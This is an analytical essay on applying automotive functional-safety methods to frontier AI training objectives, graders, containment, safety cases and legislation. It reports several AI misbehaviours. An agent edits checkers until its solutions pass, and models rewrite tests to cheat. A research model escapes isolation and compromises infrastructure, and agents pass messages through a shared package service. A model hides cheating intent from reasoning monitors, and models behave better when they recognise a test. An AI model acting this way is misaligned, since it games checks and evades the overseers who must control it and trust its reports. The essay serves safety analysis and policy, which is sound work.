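Models also write the tasks. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek built more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 task prompts. In one part, an AI agent wrote a task, a solution and a program to check the solution. If the solution failed the check, the agent changed the solution or the checker until it passed. DeepSeek then kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task with a faulty checker could survive both steps, because the agent could weaken the check and the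 model could pass by exploiting the weakness. For open-ended requests, a model graded the answers against a list of criteria specific to each prompt.

These documents establish that machine-generated objectives are ordinary practice, but not how much of a model's behaviour comes from them. OpenAI's more recent safety documents do not provide this information either. The section headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cover containment, alignment tests, monitoring, misuse and incident response, and none refers to training objectives or graders.

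### Hazards without an agreed list

The analysis of the merge began by identifying what could go wrong, before looking at the reward. The same order can be used for general-purpose AI, and developers partly follow it. OpenAI (2026) groups the risks in its governance framework under cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. But no standards body has agreed a list of hazards for general-purpose models, and OpenAI's categories leave out many ordinary harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

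The rating scales carry over less well. An ASIL rates a hazardous event partly by how often the driving situation occurs, and analysts can estimate how often cars join motorways. A question about poisons may come from a nurse or from someone planning to poison a person, and the developer cannot know before release what share will come from each. Controllability also varies. A user who reads a draft email before sending it can catch a mistake, but there may be nobody watching an agent that works overnight.

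OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) rates capabilities instead of situations, using two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized", and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. This avoids guessing at exposure, but it sets no target for how often a failure may happen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites such a target from aviation, where the American regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

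Choosing a rate for a general model would be difficult because it has so many uses. Suppose a model handles 500 million conversations a day and gives seriously harmful help in one per million. It would then do so 500 times a day, while the merge fleet at its limit would have about six violations a week. A single rate for the whole model would make little sense, because society might accept 500 cases of bad cooking advice a day but not 500 working cyberattacks.

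### An operating domain that the model can leave

The merge function has an operational design domain made up of roads, speeds and weather. A general model has no such domain, but a particular use of it can have one. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents built on language models. Its version of the domain covers the physical surroundings, the sensors and the context, and adds who has authority over an action and which social rules apply. In the paper's example, a carer tells a robot to visit three rooms and bring water if a resident needs it. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot's operational layer blocks that visit and allows the rest.

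Bensalem and colleagues' architecture has three layers. One checks the plan against the user's intentions and the rules, a second checks whether the current surroundings are within the operating domain, and a third checks the robot's movements as it makes them. All three have to work, so the system's failure rate can be as high as the sum of theirs. If each layer is right 99% of the time, the whole system is right at least 97% of the time, whether or not the layers' errors are related. For the merge, a second independent barrier could multiply small failure rates into a much smaller one, but this architecture can't do that. To limit the system to one failure in a million, each layer would need to fail no more than about once in three million. Bensalem and colleagues also set aside methods that change the model's weights, so their layers play the same role as the merge monitor and don't examine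 the training objective.

OpenAI's release stages somewhat resemble operating domains. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the November document, research models run isolated from the internet. In the next stage, employees use them for real work with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. The last stage is general release. OpenAI reviews the safety of the model and its safeguards before each move to a new stage.

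Models have broken through the first boundary. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, a research model bypassed the controls meant to keep it offline, then compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, an AI company. Agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages by writing files to a shared service for software packages, and they reached the internet through the same service. An engineer familiar with ISO 26262 would recognise this as a dependent failure, because both separations failed through one shared component.

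In September, during a training task that involved searching, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured name server. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though that excludes the time people take to give the order.

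A car can also stray outside its operating domain, as Waymo's did in the closed construction zones, but a capable agent may search for a way out if leaving would raise its score. The operating domain for such a system therefore has to be a barrier that someone has tried to break. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually attack the containment.

### Graders as tools, and the record of their work

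Under ISO 26262's scheme, a grader whose scores train a model would be TI2, like the merge generator, so its rating would depend on how well the developer could detect its mistakes. The merge team could detect mistakes with the formula R1. Similar checks exist in mathematics and programming, where software can check a proof or run hidden tests. There is no such formula for whether an answer is honest and considerate, and the usual check is a person's or another model's judgment. A developer can still plant answers with known flaws and count how many the grader catches, but this only tests for flaws that someone has thought of.

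Provenance is the easiest step to carry over. The fields from the merge record (version, instructions, settings, approver, hashes) apply to a grader without change. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI monitors every output of its frontier models in research, which suggests that it could also store the grader's version and instructions with each score with modest extra effort.

The chain behind that record is longer, though. As with a driving critic, the trace has to continue into the grader's own training, which for a language model may lead back through several generations of earlier graders. A written constitution is a good place for one branch of this chain to end, because named people can approve it, but it does not show how the grader applied the text to a particular answer.

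### Testing thousands of objectives

The break-even calculation for the merge also applies to language models. Suppose a model has to repair a program and gets 1 point if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. An honest repair works 40% of the time. The model can also cheat by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. The developer adds a grader that catches this with probability q and subtracts 2 points when it does. Cheating then scores 1 − 2q on average, which is more than the 0.4 for an honest repair if q is below 30%. On a harder problem, where honest repairs work only 10% of the time, the grader has to catch at least 45% of the cheating. The grader therefore has to catch the largest share of cheating on the hardest tasks, where it is probably least accurate.

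An engineer can do this sum for one task in a few minutes. But with 85,000 tasks, each with its own checker or criteria, ten minutes per task would take one person about 14,000 hours, or roughly eight years of work. Reviewing a random sample is more practical. If reviewers examine 3,000 tasks and find no flaws, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the tasks are flawed, but that could still mean up to about 85 tasks. Training may repeat those tasks many times, and if it rewards cheating on them, the system could start to cheat on other tasks too.

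Developers can find more of the flaws by looking at the highest-scoring answers during training, as the merge team did with the highest-scoring drives. They can also have a model search for faulty checkers, as long as that model did not write them.

With language models, unlike with the merge reward, a badly chosen objective can disable the monitor. OpenAI's November document, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it, describes a model as easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat while reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a penalty for such thoughts. Under strong enough pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. An assessor therefore has to ask whether any grader scored the model's reasoning, even if the monitor is separate and well tested.

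### Validating a model that can recognise a test

The 3/n rule applies to conversations as well as merges, so 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. Testing a language model also costs little compared with test driving. But the rule assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

In the merging example, the main doubt was whether the simulator resembled the road. A language model adds another, because it may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and they found that this reasoning itself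 reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

If a model recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and the developer can't tell from the results that this has happened.

OpenAI reduces the problem by reconstructing real sessions of Codex, its programming assistant, and observing how a new model behaves in them. This resembles replaying recorded merges with a new policy. Reconstruction helps only where real sessions exist, and a more capable model will receive requests that nobody made before. Monitoring after release provides better evidence because the model is in real use, but by then people may already have been harmed.

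### Safety cases for frontier models

In 2024, researchers proposed safety cases for frontier models, the most capable AI models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. In the merge, the runtime monitor is a control, and a policy that has learned to wait would be trustworthy. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) developed similar arguments for models that might deceive their developers, and concluded that many of the necessary assumptions still lacked convincing support.

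The first argument, that a model is unable to do serious damage, has weakened as models have improved. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. A developer whose models reach the "Critical" threshold can hardly make the first argument, so it has to argue that its controls are sufficient or that its models are trustworthy.

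Companies already use parts of the method. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provided for safety case reviews before the release of models that reach certain capability levels. A month later, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk, which judged the risk from its Claude Opus 4 model to be very low but not negligible. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further in one respect, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A car maker normally presents its safety case before release, but a research model can do damage while still learning.

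OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour.

The November document shows where the objective would matter in such a case. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring to prevent harm, because it does not yet rely on alignment alone. This is close to the split between an ASIL D monitor and a QM policy. After release, users need the model to have access to the world, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and on classifiers that block dangerous requests. The safety argument therefore depends more on the objective that shaped the model's behaviour, at the same time as more people are exposed to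 the model. A safety case for release should explain that objective in more detail than one for research.

Outside assessors are gaining access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, a procedure for disputes, and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. An embedded assessor could examine graders and training tasks without taking trade secrets away, much as an approval authority could score drives on a car maker's own computers. However, OpenAI does not promise access to graders and training tasks in its published list of subjects.

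### What laws put on record

The EU's AI Act has the most specific documentation duty. Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their key design choices and the reasons for them, "what the model is designed to optimise", and where the training data came from. For models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, providers must also document any alignment and fine-tuning. They must give these documents to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of training content that states whether they used AI-generated data.

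This is close to a provenance record for objectives, but it does not explicitly require a provider to state who or what computed the reward. A provider could write that it optimised the model for helpful and harmless answers without disclosing that another model judged which answers were helpful and harmless. It is also unclear whether grades count as training data. The AI Office could settle both questions by asking for the graders' versions and instructions as part of the training method.

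American law has nothing as specific. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU rules, and lists ISO 42001, a standard for AI management systems, among its influences. ISO 42001 is a process standard, so certification under it has the same limits as any process certificate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on regulation that requires developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such a framework describes what a company intends to do for all its models, so it doesn't establish provenance, which concerns what the company did for a particular model.

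Three federal proposals could add more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) covers an earlier version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act. The last column of the table is an inference about how an authority could use each text.

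| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty | How it could cover objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | In force | Documentation of training, design choices and what the model optimises | The AI Office asks who or what computed the reward |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; safety standards set by government | Evaluators inspect graders and tasks on site |
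| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Approval before release | The regulator makes a provenance record part of the application |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | July version: model cards, independent audits, incident reports | Auditors examine the objective, and the model card names the graders |

The SAFE AI Act offers the strongest basis. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could interpret this as requiring a named person to approve the principles, the graders and the sampling plan for generated tasks. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency as the legislation's main elements, and does not mention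 training objectives.

Audits may come sooner than any of these laws. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. OpenAI has also announced its support for two California bills, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. It would be sensible for those standards to require that auditors can recognise a bad objective.

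### The case for borrowing

Functional safety assesses how a system fails separately from how well it usually works, a distinction that common tests of language models do not make. Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear and automotive practice to measure, besides accuracy, whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and limits the harm when it does. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

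Their consistency measure illustrates the difference. For a task that an agent completes with probability p, consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, because engineers can plan around a task that never works. An agent that usually succeeds is harder to plan around, since a customer who has seen it issue nine refunds correctly may not check the tenth.

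A second reason is that borrowed methods make developers write down what they would otherwise leave implicit. When a developer has to state which hazards it considered, what the grader rewarded and who accepted the remaining risk, critics can dispute specific claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related demand that the country not accept important AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

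### False assurance and slow standards

Opponents can answer that applying safety engineering terms to general-purpose AI suggests a precision that does not exist. Bensalem and colleagues, who favour certified layers, accept that nobody can list an agent's possible failures in advance and that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for safety-critical uses. An integrity level for a chatbot might look like an ASIL to a buyer but lack the hazard analysis that gives an ASIL its meaning.

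Even a carefully designed safety score can be misleading. The score that Rabanser and colleagues propose is 1 minus the rate of rule violations multiplied by their average severity, where low severity counts as 0.25 and high severity as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99. An agent that commits a violation as serious as deleting a database in 1% of tasks gets the same score, although most customers would accept only the first agent. The researchers keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare, severe failures. They also use a language model to identify which rules the agent broke, so an assessor would have to check that model too.

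The choice of assessor can create false assurance too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims for AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies selected. OpenAI's embedded assessors do not fully answer this objection, because OpenAI arranged the programme. UL 4600 has the same weakness, but an assessor judging the merge can at least check the car's behaviour against centuries of road law and decades of crash statistics.

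The other main objection is that standards and laws change too slowly for AI. If the third edition of ISO 26262 appears in 2027 as expected, it will come about nine years after the second. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework 16 months after the April 2025 version. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom says AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He supports the FRONTIER Act and would rely on competing independent verifiers instead of fixed rules.

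The objection is strong against detailed technical limits. A required pass mark on a named benchmark could be useless within months, and a standard written for chatbots in 2023 would have been little use for teams of 10,000 agents. The objection is weaker against duties to keep records and submit to outside checks. A rule can require a developer to record which model graded its training, on whose instructions and with what measured error rate, regardless of how capable the model is. Company frameworks can change faster than standards, but the company also decides when to change them, so an outside body should set at least those duties.
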